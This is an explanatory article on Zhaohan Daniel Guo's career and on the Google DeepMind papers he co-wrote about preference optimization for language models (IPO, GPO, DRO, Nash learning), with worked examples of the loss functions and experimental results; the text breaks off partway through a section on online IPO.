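# Zhaohan Daniel Guo and the theory of preference optimization

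## Who is Zhaohan Daniel Guo, and what problem do these papers address?

Zhaohan Daniel Guo is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In 2023 and 2024, Guo co-wrote six papers on preference optimization, the training of language models on human judgements of their answers. The papers examine the assumptions behind the standard methods, propose alternatives, and compare training on a fixed collection of answers with training on answers the model has just written.

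### Career and earlier research

Guo earned a PhD under Emma Brunskill, a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. Brunskill's group page at Stanford University lists Guo among former PhD students and gives a research post at DeepMind as the next job. The page does not name the university that granted the degree. It was probably Carnegie Mellon, since Brunskill taught there from 2011 until moving to Stanford in 2017, according to the encyclopedia article *Emma Brunskill*.

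The dblp publication list *Zhaohan Guo*, which still gave Google DeepMind as the affiliation in November 2025, shows Guo's papers with Brunskill starting in 2015. Several concern "probably approximately correct" learning, whose algorithms are proven to act, with high probability, almost as well as possible after a limited amount of experience. A 2016 paper gives such an algorithm for settings where the learner observes only part of its situation. A 2017 paper, with Philip Thomas as a third author, is about estimating how well one way of acting would do using data produced by another.

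By 2018 Guo was publishing with Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar (a former postdoc of Brunskill's), Bilal Piot and Rémi Munos, all of whom later worked on the preference papers. His subject was now representation learning, which studies how a system can compress raw input, such as the image on a screen, into a short list of numbers that keeps what matters. In much of this work, networks predict these lists, called "latents", instead of raw pixels.

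Guo, Avila Pires and colleagues (2020) introduced PBL, a method for learning representations, in *Bootstrap Latent-Predictive Representations for Multitask Reinforcement Learning*. The agent compresses its history into a representation and uses it to predict latents, which are learned encodings of observations, several steps ahead. The latents are in turn trained to predict the agent's representation. PBL outperformed the best existing deep reinforcement learning agents on DMLab-30, a suite of thirty tasks in three-dimensional worlds.

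BYOL, introduced in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020), applies a related idea to still images. Guo is the ninth of the paper's fourteen authors. The method distorts the same picture in two ways and trains one network to predict what a second network, a slow-moving average of the first, computes from the other version. Unlike earlier methods, BYOL doesn't need "negative pairs", which are different images whose representations the training pushes apart. By training only a simple linear classifier on top of the finished representation, Grill and colleagues reached 74.3% accuracy on the ImageNet classification benchmark with a standard network and 79.6% with a larger one.

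Guo, Thakoor and colleagues (2022) used this kind of prediction as a source of curiosity in *BYOL-Explore*. The agent predicts its own future latents and is rewarded for its prediction error, so it seeks out situations it cannot yet predict. *BYOL-Explore* achieved superhuman scores on the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore, and clearly beat earlier exploration methods on DM-HARD-8, a set of 3D navigation and manipulation tasks. Guo and colleagues limit the claim to fairly deterministic environments.

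After the preference papers, Guo returned to representation learning and reinforcement learning in three papers from 2025: *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*, *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* and *Representation Learning via Non-Contrastive Mutual Information*. Guo is first author of the last.

### Guo's part in the preference papers

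Guo co-wrote all six preference papers, but Guo's place in the author order varies. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), a training method meant to resist overfitting to recorded choices, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Guo is fourth of seven authors on the paper itself, though dblp lists Guo second for the conference version. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) aimed instead for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. Guo is sixth of eighteen authors on that paper and one of nine marked as equal contributors.

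Guo had a larger role in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), sharing first authorship with Daniele Calandriello. The paper brought these two lines of work together and developed an online form of IPO. Guo is also second author of *Generalized Preference Optimization* (GPO), which treats several training losses as members of one family, and third author of *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, which introduced DRO, a method that learns from ratings of single answers.

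*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the last of these papers, is the only one with a direct account of what Guo did. According to the contribution statement at its end, Yunhao Tang started the project, ran experiments and wrote the draft. Guo worked with Tang to develop the hypotheses as results came in, and helped analyse the key experiments and structure the presentation. It is safest to treat the arguments in the other papers as the shared views of their authors.

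### From human choices to a reward

One prompt with two answers can illustrate the problem these papers address. Suppose someone asks a language model to explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue. Answer A is that sunlight contains all colours and that air bounces the blue part around the most. Answer B is the formula for Rayleigh scattering. Ten people compare the two, and eight choose A.

A preference dataset is a list of such comparisons, each with a prompt x, a winning answer y_w and a losing answer y_l. Three probability distributions over answers matter here. The policy, π, is the language model in training. The reference policy, π_ref, is the same model before preference training. The data policy, μ, produced the answers in the dataset and may be an older model, a mixture of models or human writers. The papers treat a complete answer as a single action, so the model makes one choice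 per prompt, which is then judged.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the comparisons in two stages. The first stage fits a reward model, which takes a prompt and one answer and returns a single number r. People have supplied choices, not numbers, so something has to connect the two. The usual connection is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

p(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

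The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a large lead for A gives close to 100%. In the example, a probability of 80% requires r(A) to exceed r(B) by the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 5 to both doesn't change the probability. Munos and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, which turn a record of wins and losses into one number per player.

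To fit the reward model, developers minimize the average of −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) over the dataset. This loss is large when the model scores the losing answer much higher than the winning one, and small when it ranks the pair correctly. With eight votes for A and two for B, the average loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by about 1.39. Azar and colleagues note that if human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted probabilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows.

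That "if" is a strong assumption. Suppose B in turn beats a third answer, C, in 80% of comparisons. Each win is at odds of four to one, and under Bradley-Terry the odds multiply, so A has to beat C at sixteen to one, or about 94% of the time. But real people might prefer A to C only narrowly, or even prefer C, and then no way of assigning one score to each answer could reproduce all three results.

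### Keeping the policy close to its starting point

In the second stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its answers score well, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The quantity to maximize is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is an average over prompts x and answers y sampled from the policy being trained. The KL divergence is the average, over those same answers, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the trained policy concentrates on answers that are unlikely under the reference policy. The regularization strength τ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence, so a larger τ keeps the policy closer to where it started.

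Azar and colleagues describe the penalty as a guard against drift. Drift is also risky because the reward model was trained on answers generated by μ. Its scores for very different text are extrapolations, and a policy trained hard to maximize them may produce answers that score well but aren't good.

This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy gives every answer a probability proportional to

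π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / τ)

so it starts from the reference policy and multiplies up the answers with high reward. Pretend for a moment that A and B are the only possible answers and that the reference policy gives each of them 50%. With τ = 1 the best policy chooses A 80% of the time, the same share as the human vote. With τ = 2 it chooses A about 67% of the time, and with τ = 0.5 about 94%. At τ = 0.1 the odds in favour of A pass a million to one, even though two people in ten preferred B. How strongly a policy acts on a preference therefore depends on τ as well as on the preference itself.

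A real language model has too many possible answers for anyone to compute the formula directly, so RLHF approaches the solution by trial. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) raises the probability of those that scored well.

### Training without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2023 that the exact solution permits a shortcut, which they called direct preference optimization (DPO). It rests on a quantity that recurs in most of Guo's preference papers, the log-ratio gap:

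h = log(π(y_w) / π(y_l)) − log(π_ref(y_w) / π_ref(y_l))

h measures how much more the trained policy favours the winning answer over the losing one than the reference policy did. Suppose the reference policy gives A, the winning answer, a log-probability of −42 and B a log-probability of −40, so it favours B, the scattering formula, by 2. After some training the figures are −41 and −43, so the policy favours A by 2, and h = 2 − (−2) = 4. Trained log-probabilities of −50 and −52 would also give h = 4, because h depends only on the gap between the two answers under each policy. So h can rise even when both answers become less likely.

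The shortcut comes from taking the exact solution and reading it backwards. For the best policy, the log-probability of an answer equals its log-probability under the reference policy, plus r(y)/τ, minus a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The constant is what makes the formula hard to compute, because it involves a sum over all possible answers. Subtracting the expression for the loser from the expression for the winner removes it, and leaves

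r(y_w) − r(y_l) = τh

The policy's own probabilities now stand in for the reward gap. Putting τh into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

−log σ(τh)

At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so h is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. In the example with h = 4 and τ = 0.1, σ(0.4) is about 0.60 and the loss has fallen to 0.51. At this τ, h would have to reach about 13.9 to express the 80% preference.

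DPO needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning, so it is simpler to run and needs less compute. In theory, RLHF and DPO have the same best policy when the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and the reward model is optimal. Azar and colleagues challenge these conditions. They argue that RLHF relies on two approximations: that single scores can replace comparisons between pairs, and that a reward model remains accurate on the new kinds of answers a policy produces as it changes. DPO avoids the second by dropping the reward model but still depends on the first. IPO avoids both by working directly with the probability that one answer is preferred to another. Nash learning also drops single scores, and it replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts how often people prefer the first.

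### Offline and online data

The remaining choice is where the answers come from. In offline training, as in the usual form of DPO, they come from a fixed dataset, so the comparisons stay the same even though the policy may change a great deal over thousands of updates. In online training, the current policy generates two new answers to the prompt, a judge picks the winner, and the update uses that pair. The updated policy then generates the next pair. People can rarely judge answers that quickly, so a trained preference model usually does it.

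With offline data, as in the sky example, the DPO loss on the recorded pair depends only on the probabilities of A and B. If training lowers both, some other answer must become more likely, perhaps an answer D that no person has ever compared with anything. Calandriello and colleagues warn that a policy can achieve a low loss this way while choosing bad answers outside the data. In online training, the policy would start to sample D once it became likely, and the judge would compare it with another answer.

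Whether a method is online does not depend on whether it has a reward model. RLHF is online by this definition because the policy generates the answers that the reward model scores, while DPO and IPO can run online or offline with the same loss. Tang and colleagues therefore compare online and offline versions of IPO that differ only in how they obtain answers. Both start from the same preference data. The offline version trains the policy on the data directly, and the online version trains a preference model on it and uses that model to judge new answers, so neither gets extra human judgements.

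## How can a model learn from recorded human judgements without overfitting them?

Most preference datasets hold one judgement per pair of answers, which can't show whether 99% of people would agree with it or only 55%. Overfitting here means training the policy as though everyone would agree. Azar and colleagues argue that DPO is prone to this because of the way its objective converts preferences into rewards.

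### One objective behind RLHF and DPO

Their starting point is a general objective called ΨPO, or Ψ-preference optimization (Ψ is the Greek letter psi):

maximize E[Ψ(p(y beats y′))] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The policy being trained produces the answer y, and the data policy μ produces a rival answer y′. p(y beats y′) is the share of people who prefer y to y′. Ψ, which can be any non-decreasing function, sets how much credit the policy gets for that share. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy.

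Suppose Ψ is the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of y beating y′ are r(y) − r(y′). The average over rivals is then r(y) minus a term that is the same for every y, so the objective has the same best policy as RLHF and DPO.

But the log-odds curve is very steep near its ends. Raising an answer's win rate from 50% to 80% adds 1.39 to its log-odds, and raising it from 98% to 99.5% adds 1.40. A small gain where judgements are nearly unanimous therefore counts as much as a large gain on a contested question.

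### Why unanimous judgements cancel the penalty

If one answer is preferred 100% of the time, the log-odds are infinite, so the reward gap between the two answers must be infinite too. The best policy then gives the losing answer zero probability, whatever the value of τ.

People rarely all prefer the same answer, but small samples of raters often do. If 80% of people prefer answer A, three raters will all choose A about half the time, and a record from a single rater is always unanimous. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) report in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the vast majority of datasets either use one rater per pair or publish only the aggregated choice.

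When a pair has one recorded winner, the DPO loss, −log σ(τh), keeps falling as h grows, so it has no minimum. The parameter τ affects only how fast it falls. Developers can stop training early, but then the number of training steps, rather than τ, determines how far the policy moves.

RLHF uses the same data, so its ideal rewards are infinite as well. In practice the reward model never reaches them, partly because developers regularize it. Suppose the reward gap between A and B stops at 3 and the reference policy chooses each answer half the time. The best policy then picks A 95% of the time at τ = 1 and 57% of the time at τ = 10, so τ still controls how closely the policy follows the reference. Azar and colleagues conclude that this underfitting of the reward model protects RLHF, and that DPO loses the protection by removing the reward model. This is plausible, but their experiments don't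 test it because they compare only DPO and IPO.

### From the identity function to a squared loss

Their remedy is to choose a Ψ that stays finite. The simplest is the identity, Ψ(q) = q, which gives identity preference optimization its name. The policy now maximizes its plain win rate against μ, minus the KL penalty. Write p(y beats μ) for the chance that y beats an answer drawn from μ. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

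π_ref(y) · exp(p(y beats μ) / τ)

A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so training can multiply the odds between two answers by at most e^(1/τ), which is about 2.7 at τ = 1. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) proves matching results about the limiting behaviour of IPO and DPO. Because win rates are bounded, the IPO result does not need the restriction on human preferences that the DPO result requires.

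Running reinforcement learning on this objective would require a model of the win rates. Azar and colleagues avoid this with a four-step derivation.

1. Take the logarithm of the formula above for two answers and subtract. For the best policy, h = (p(y beats μ) − p(y′ beats μ)) / τ.
2. Square the difference between the two sides and average it over pairs drawn from μ. The best policy brings this loss to zero, and no other policy does if μ and π_ref cover the same answers.
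3. Replace the unknown difference in win rates with the recorded judgement, I, which is 1 if y won and 0 if it lost. For any single pair this is a crude substitute. Over the whole distribution, though, the two losses differ only by a constant. The proof requires both answers to be independent draws from the same μ, so the guarantee lapses for datasets that pair answers from different sources.
4. Use every record twice, once with the winner first (I = 1) and once with the loser first (I = 0). This gives ½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²]. One term pulls h towards 1/τ and the other towards 0, so the sum is smallest halfway between.

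Up to a constant and a scaling factor, the IPO loss for one comparison is therefore

(h − 1/(2τ))²

Unlike the DPO loss, it rises again once h passes its target.

For example, suppose there are only two answers, everyone prefers A to B, and both μ and the reference policy choose each answer half the time. A wins 75% of the time against an answer drawn from μ, because half of those answers are B, which always loses to A, and half are A itself, which counts as half a win. B wins 25% of the time. IPO then gives A a probability of σ(0.5/τ), which is 0.51 at τ = 10, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.99 at τ = 0.1, while DPO gives A a probability of 1 at every τ.

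Azar and colleagues also trained small policies on a sampled dataset of three judgements about three answers: a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. Each policy consisted of three adjustable numbers, converted into probabilities. They ran 18,000 training steps for each setting and repeated every run with 10 random seeds. DPO converged on always choosing a, however large τ was. IPO stayed near the uniform reference policy when τ was large and moved towards a as τ shrank.

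No policy can meet all three IPO targets here, because the value of h for a over c must equal the sum of the other two values. Minimizing the loss gives h = 1/(3τ) for each neighbouring pair and 2/(3τ) for a over c. These values equal the differences between the answers' win rates against a uniform μ (83%, 50% and 17%), divided by τ. At τ = 1, the policy chooses a, b and c about 45%, 32% and 23% of the time.

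### Objections to IPO

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticizes IPO for using the same target for every pair. By its analysis, the uniform target strengthens the training signal on pairs of nearly equal quality and weakens it on pairs where one answer is clearly better. The three-answer case partly answers this objection, because the records combine and the fitted gap for a over c is twice the gap for a over b. Repeated votes on the same pair also combine. With eight votes for A and two for B, the IPO loss is lowest at h = 0.3/τ, below the usual target of 0.5/τ. But when a dataset has only two answers per prompt and one vote on them, there is nothing to combine within the prompt, so the objection applies except to the extent that the model generalizes across similar prompts.

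Chen and colleagues prove that IPO can reach zero loss on a pair and still leave the policy favouring the losing answer. This happens whenever the reference policy favours the loser by more than 1/(2τ) in log-probability. The earlier reference policy favours B, the losing answer, over A by 2. At τ = 1 the target for h is 0.5, so a perfectly trained policy still favours B by 1.5. It would favour A only if τ were below 0.25.

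DPO has a similar weakness in practice. Chen and colleagues used it to train three language models on a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. In the run they describe in detail, which used the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs when validation loss was lowest.

Ranking accuracy measures how often a model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. How much it matters depends on what one expects of the method. The training objective rewards a change in probabilities relative to the reference policy, and a strong penalty is supposed to preserve some of that policy's ordering of answers. Probability is also a poor guide to quality, because longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's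 quality. In their DPO runs, it rose with the win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the model's answers, but only while the model stayed near its starting point. After that, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

Like offline DPO, offline IPO places no direct constraint on answers missing from the data. Azar and colleagues give an example in which the reference policy can produce three answers but μ produces only two. Any policy with the right ratio between the probabilities of the two recorded answers has zero loss, even one that almost always chooses the third.

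IPO holds up better when preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure such violations by adding the log-odds of preferring A over B, B over C and C over A. If a single score for each answer explains the preferences, the sum is zero. If A beats B and B beats C 80% of the time each, but A beats C only 55% of the time, the sum is about 2.6. They prove that a larger network can remove the error due to limited capacity but not the error due to these violations, so DPO cannot reach the lowest possible loss on such data. IPO avoids this problem because each answer's win rate against μ is defined for any pattern of preferences.

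A drawback of IPO is that its best policy depends on which competing answers μ supplies, whereas RLHF's objective does not depend on them under an exact Bradley-Terry model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives an explicit formula for the IPO policy that separates the influence of the sampled answers from that of the reference policy.

### Many losses, similar results

IPO and DPO differ only in the function they apply to h. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, build a family of methods, GPO, on this observation. They treat reward modelling as a classification problem, in which the model predicts which of two answers won. Statisticians have long trained classifiers by minimizing a smooth function f of the prediction, because the number of errors is hard to minimize directly. In reward modelling, the prediction is the gap between the two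 answers' rewards. GPO replaces this gap with τh, so the loss becomes f(τh). The function f should be convex and slope downwards at zero, so that training starts by moving the policy towards the winner.

| Classification loss | f(z), where z = τh | Preference method | Slope once h is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | DPO | negative, fading to zero |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | none before GPO | negative, fading to zero |
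| Savage | 1 / (1 + e^z)² | none before GPO | negative, fading to zero |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | SLiC | zero |
| Truncated squared | max(0, 1 − z)² | none before GPO | zero |
| Squared | (z − 1)² | IPO | positive |

SLiC is a 2023 method by Zhao and colleagues. The GPO paper includes the Savage loss, although that loss isn't convex. GPO's squared loss has its target at h = 1/τ, while the original IPO loss has its target at 1/(2τ), so a given τ in GPO corresponds to τ/2 in IPO.

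GPO is easy to confuse with ΨPO. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) defines ΨPO as a convex function of the scaled log-ratio gap, which is GPO's construction. In the original papers, ΨPO applies Ψ to the probability that people prefer an answer, while GPO applies f to the scaled log-ratio gap, τh.

The differences in the last column of the table explain how strongly each method regularizes. With a logistic loss, the slope never reaches zero, so h keeps increasing. A hinge loss stops raising h once it reaches the target, and a squared loss lowers h if it goes past the target. Tang and colleagues repeated the three-answer experiment with all six losses at a strength of 1. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses ended up always choosing the best answer, while the other three stayed closer to the reference policy.

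The losses differ less early in training, when h is near zero. Any smooth f is then approximately a constant, plus a term that rewards a higher h, plus a penalty on h². This approximation is the IPO loss with a rescaled τ. The logistic loss scales τ by one half, so DPO needs about twice the τ to match the squared loss at the start, and more as h grows.

To test whether the choice of loss matters for language models, Tang and colleagues trained models to summarize text. In one experiment, an 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human raters. It relabelled the whole dataset and later judged the results, so its preferences counted as the true ones. The researchers trained much smaller policies for 20,000 steps each, using each loss with a range of τ values. As the policies moved away from the reference, their win rate first rose and then fell, a sign of overfitting to the training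 signal. The curves for the six losses looked alike and peaked at a similar win rate and KL divergence. The squared and truncated squared losses did best at τ near 1, and most of the others at τ near 10.

Another experiment trained models on the original human judgements and used Google's PaLM 2 model as the judge on 2,000 texts. All six losses did best with τ between 0.1 and 1. None clearly beat the others, and the choice of loss mattered less than the choice of τ.

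These results only partly support the case for IPO. Its squared loss makes τ a more dependable control, as the theory predicts, but a well-tuned DPO model performed about as well. Tang and colleagues note that real preferences are almost never unanimous, so the extreme behaviour seen in the three-answer experiment is less of a concern in practice. However, the evidence covers only one task and small models, and six of the seven people who developed IPO also worked on GPO.

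### Why the offline penalty differs from KL divergence

All these losses aim to keep the policy near the reference, but they measure the distance with a penalty on h² averaged over answers in the dataset, which came from μ. The KL divergence instead averages over answers the current policy would produce. Tang and colleagues show that the two penalties push the policy in the same direction if the pairs come from the current policy. With a fixed dataset, they can push it in different directions, because a policy may match the reference closely on recorded answers and drift far from it on others.

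A small numerical example in the paper demonstrates this. The reference policy is a curve with three humps, and the trained policy is the same curve shifted sideways. Both penalties are zero when there is no shift. But the offline penalty also has low points at other shifts, where the KL divergence is not small, and training could settle at one of these.

The summarization models showed a milder version of the problem. With a large τ, the offline penalty and the KL divergence rose together. With a small τ, the policy moved quickly and the two were less closely related. Even when they rose together, the KL divergence was roughly ten times as large, growing from about 0.3 to 32 while the offline penalty grew from about 0.03 to 3. A small change in the offline penalty, which training controls, can therefore mean a large change in the KL divergence, which RLHF is meant to limit. Offline methods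 still limit the KL divergence to some extent, because training starts at the reference policy, where the two quantities agree best.

### Learning from single ratings

The methods described so far all need pairs of answers. Paid raters usually compare them, and choosing between two answers gets harder as models improve. Chatbot users can instead rate a single answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and these ratings cost little to collect. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) proposes direct reward optimization (DRO) for such data, in which each record holds a prompt, one answer and a numerical rating r.

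DRO starts from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, written for one answer:

r(x, y) − V(x) = τ log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

V(x) is a baseline for the prompt. It equals τ times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/τ) over the reference policy's answers. In DPO and IPO this term cancels between the two answers. With single answers nothing cancels, so DRO trains a second network to estimate V and minimizes

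½ (r(x, y) − V(x) − τ log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)))²

The effect of a rating depends on the baseline, V. If nearly every reference answer to a prompt earns a thumbs-up, V is close to that rating and one more thumbs-up barely changes the policy. If most answers fail, the same thumbs-up raises an answer's probability sharply. For example, if the reference policy chooses A and B equally often, and A is rated 1 and B is rated 0, then at τ = 1 the baseline is 0.62 and the best policy chooses A 73% of the time. Finite ratings give finite targets, so a single high rating cannot cancel the regularization as a single recorded preference can in DPO.

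Richemond and colleagues prove that if μ and π_ref cover the same answers, the correct policy and baseline together are the only solution. The two networks can learn side by side without any constraint linking them, but errors in V still carry over into the policy. Leaving out the baseline would bias the updates because the answers come from μ, whereas in ordinary policy-gradient methods the baseline only reduces noise. In practice, after 10,000 steps, the version with separate networks beat the starting model in 76.6% of comparisons, against 55.5% for a version in which the policy and baseline shared one network.

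The main comparison was between DRO and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), an earlier method for learning from single ratings that draws on a psychological theory of how people weigh gains and losses. KTO assumes the same normalizing constant for every prompt in a batch, whereas DRO learns a baseline for each prompt. The experimenters trained T5 language models on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated answers, and used PaLM 2 to judge the models' answers. DRO beat KTO in 63.4% of comparisons between models with 770 million parameters and in 57.5% between models with 3 billion. Against the starting model, the larger DRO model won 81.5% of comparisons and the larger KTO model won 78.2%.

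DRO had the advantage of more information in this test because it used the full numerical ratings. KTO needs a yes-or-no label, so the experimenters marked an answer as good if its rating was above the batch average. According to Chen and colleagues' description of the dataset, the ratings came from GPT-4 rather than from the everyday users whose feedback motivates the method. Richemond and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few tasks and only modest model sizes.

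## What should a model aim for when human preferences form cycles?

The best IPO policy depends on which answers the data policy μ supplies for comparison. Nash learning from human feedback removes this dependence by searching for a policy whose answers are preferred at least half the time against those of any other policy. Munos and colleagues developed it partly to handle cyclic preferences.

### How a group can have cyclic preferences

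Suppose three people rank three answers from best to worst. The first person's order is 3, 1, 2, the second's is 2, 3, 1, and the third's is 1, 2, 3. Two of the three prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. Voting theorists call this Condorcet's paradox, and Munos and colleagues use a version of it to show that a group can have cyclic preferences even when no member does.

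The answers' scores would have to satisfy r(1) > r(2) > r(3) > r(1), which is impossible. A reward model fitted equally to these three people's preferences would give all the answers the same score and predict a 50–50 split between any two, where the true split is two to one.

A preference model can represent the cycle because it takes both answers as input. Munos and colleagues made theirs by prompting a language model to pick the better of two summaries and training it on human choices. At 3 billion parameters, its choices matched those of the human raters about 78% of the time, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size. They also prove that when the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit, the best reward model depends on the mix of answers in its training data. An ideal preference model stays the same whatever the mix, because the share of people who prefer one answer to another doesn't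 depend on how the pair was chosen.

### Maximizing reward and finding the equilibrium

The main example in the paper has three answers and three types of people. Type 1 always prefers answer 2 to answer 1, type 2 always prefers answer 1 to answer 3, and type 3 always prefers answer 3 to answer 2. On the remaining pairs, each type chooses at random. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and the other two types make up 1/3 + ε/2 each. With ε = 0.06, the shares are about 27%, 36% and 36%.

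Across the population, answer 2 beats answer 1 in 64% of comparisons, answer 1 beats answer 3 in 68%, and answer 3 beats answer 2 in 68%. Against an answer picked at random from the three, each equally likely, answer 1 wins 51.5% of the time, answer 3 wins 50% and answer 2 wins 48.5%. A reward model fitted to evenly sampled pairs ranks the answers in that order, so a policy that maximizes reward always gives answer 1, even though most people prefer answer 2 to it.

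The Nash equilibrium is to give answers 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of about 0.36, 0.36 and 0.27. Every answer wins exactly half the time against this mixture, so an opponent gains nothing by favouring any of them.

If ε is −0.06 instead, type 1 becomes the most common, and the reward-maximizing policy switches from always giving answer 1 to always giving answer 2. The equilibrium shifts only to about 0.30, 0.30 and 0.39. Munos and colleagues argue that the mixture better reflects the population's diversity and is less sensitive to small changes in the population's makeup.

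However, the contrast is sharpest without a KL penalty, so the example counts most against RLHF with weak regularization. For ε = 0.06, the fitted rewards are about 0.06, −0.06 and 0. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 1, RLHF would choose the answers about 35%, 31% and 33% of the time, and these probabilities would also change smoothly with ε. With a weaker penalty of τ = 0.05, it would choose answer 1 about 72% of the time.

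Maximizing reward and maximizing win rate can also favor different policies when the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly. In another example from the paper, three answers have scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must give the first answer exactly twice as often as the second. Mixing the first two answers gives the highest average reward. But the third answer beats that mixture in 50.5% of comparisons, because the second answer's high score raises the mixture's average reward more than it raises its chance of winning.

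### The regularized game

To keep the solution near the reference policy, Munos and colleagues add the KL penalty to the game. Two players each choose a policy, and the payoff to π against π′ is

p(π beats π′) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

Each player pays for moving away from the reference policy and gains when the opponent does. The two payoffs always add up to 1. For any τ above zero the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy π*:

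π*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(p(y beats π*) / τ)

This is the formula for the best IPO policy, with π* in place of μ. In this game, another policy can still beat π* more than half the time, but only by moving further from the reference policy, and the extra penalty cancels the gain.

Because π* appears on both sides of the formula, an algorithm has to approach it step by step. The one in the paper is Nash-MD, where MD stands for mirror descent, a standard optimization method. One step with learning rate η has two parts:

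1. Mix the current policy π_t with the reference policy geometrically. The mixture gives each answer a probability proportional to π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ).
2. Improve against the mixture. Multiply each answer's probability under the mixture by exp(η · p(y beats the mixture)), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

In the three-answer example with ε = 0.06, a uniform reference policy, τ = 0.1 and η = 2.5, a current policy might give answers 1, 2 and 3 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. Mixing changes this to about 70%, 15% and 15%. Against the mixture, answer 1 wins 51% of the time, answer 2 wins 57% and answer 3 wins 40%. The new policy gives them about 71.1%, 17.5% and 11.4% of the time. Answer 2 gains because it beats answer 1, which the policy was overusing.

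If the learning rate falls as 2/(τ(t+2)), then after T steps the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most

8 / (τ²(T+1))

This bound applies to the last policy. Many older methods for solving games guarantee only that the average of all past policies converges, while the current policy may keep circling the equilibrium. Using that average with a large language model would mean storing many copies of the model and sampling from them, whereas Nash-MD needs only the current and reference policies.

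The guarantee assumes a separate adjustable probability for every answer, which a neural network doesn't have. It is also weak when τ is small. At τ = 0.008, the value in the paper's language-model experiments, the bound after 10,000 steps is still about 12.5.

### The summarization test

For language models, Munos and colleagues replace the exact step with a gradient update. The current policy generates one summary, an opponent generates another, and the preference model's output for the pair is used as the reward. Computing the geometric mixture over whole answers is infeasible, so the opponent mixes the current and reference policies' predictions one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which gives a somewhat different distribution. The reference policy's weight in the mixture becomes a separate setting. At 0, the policy competes with itself (self-play), and at 1, it learns a best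 response to the starting model.

A variant called Nash-EMA trains the policy against an opponent whose parameters are a moving average of the policy's past parameters. This approximates training against a mixture of past policies without storing them, though averaging parameters is not exactly the same as averaging policies.

The researchers trained each model for 10,000 steps to summarize Reddit posts. PaLM 2 then judged 2,000 samples for each pair of models, which gives a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points.

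| Opponent during training | Win rate against the RLHF baseline |
|---|---|
| Current policy (self-play) | 48.9% |
| Mixture, weight 0.125 | 59.8% |
| Mixture, weight 0.25 | 51.9% |
| Mixture, weight 0.375 | 56.1% |
| Mixture, weight 0.5 | 50.1% |
| Mixture, weight 0.625 | 43.6% |
| Mixture, weight 0.75 | 28.4% |
| Starting model (best response) | 14.8% |
| Nash-EMA, two settings, final policy | 46.8% and 32.0% |

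A small share of the reference policy helped, but the exact ranking is uncertain because the dip at 0.25 is larger than sampling error in the judging would explain. The best-response result is also hard to interpret, because that model was trained specifically to beat the starting model but did so less often (94.3%) than any other trained model in the comparison. It evidently had not reached its target, possibly because the verdicts carry little information about how to improve once a policy wins nearly every comparison.

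Munos and colleagues say they did not intend the test to show that one method is superior. The RLHF baseline used a reward model while the other methods used a preference model, and the two models may differ in quality. The researchers also did not tune the settings heavily.

### Online IPO as self-play

Nash-MD trains a model through a game, while IPO minimizes a squared loss on recorded pairs. Calandriello and colleagues show that the two methods are equivalent when IPO trains on the model's own answers instead. Each update in this online version of IPO treats the newly judged pair as fixed data.

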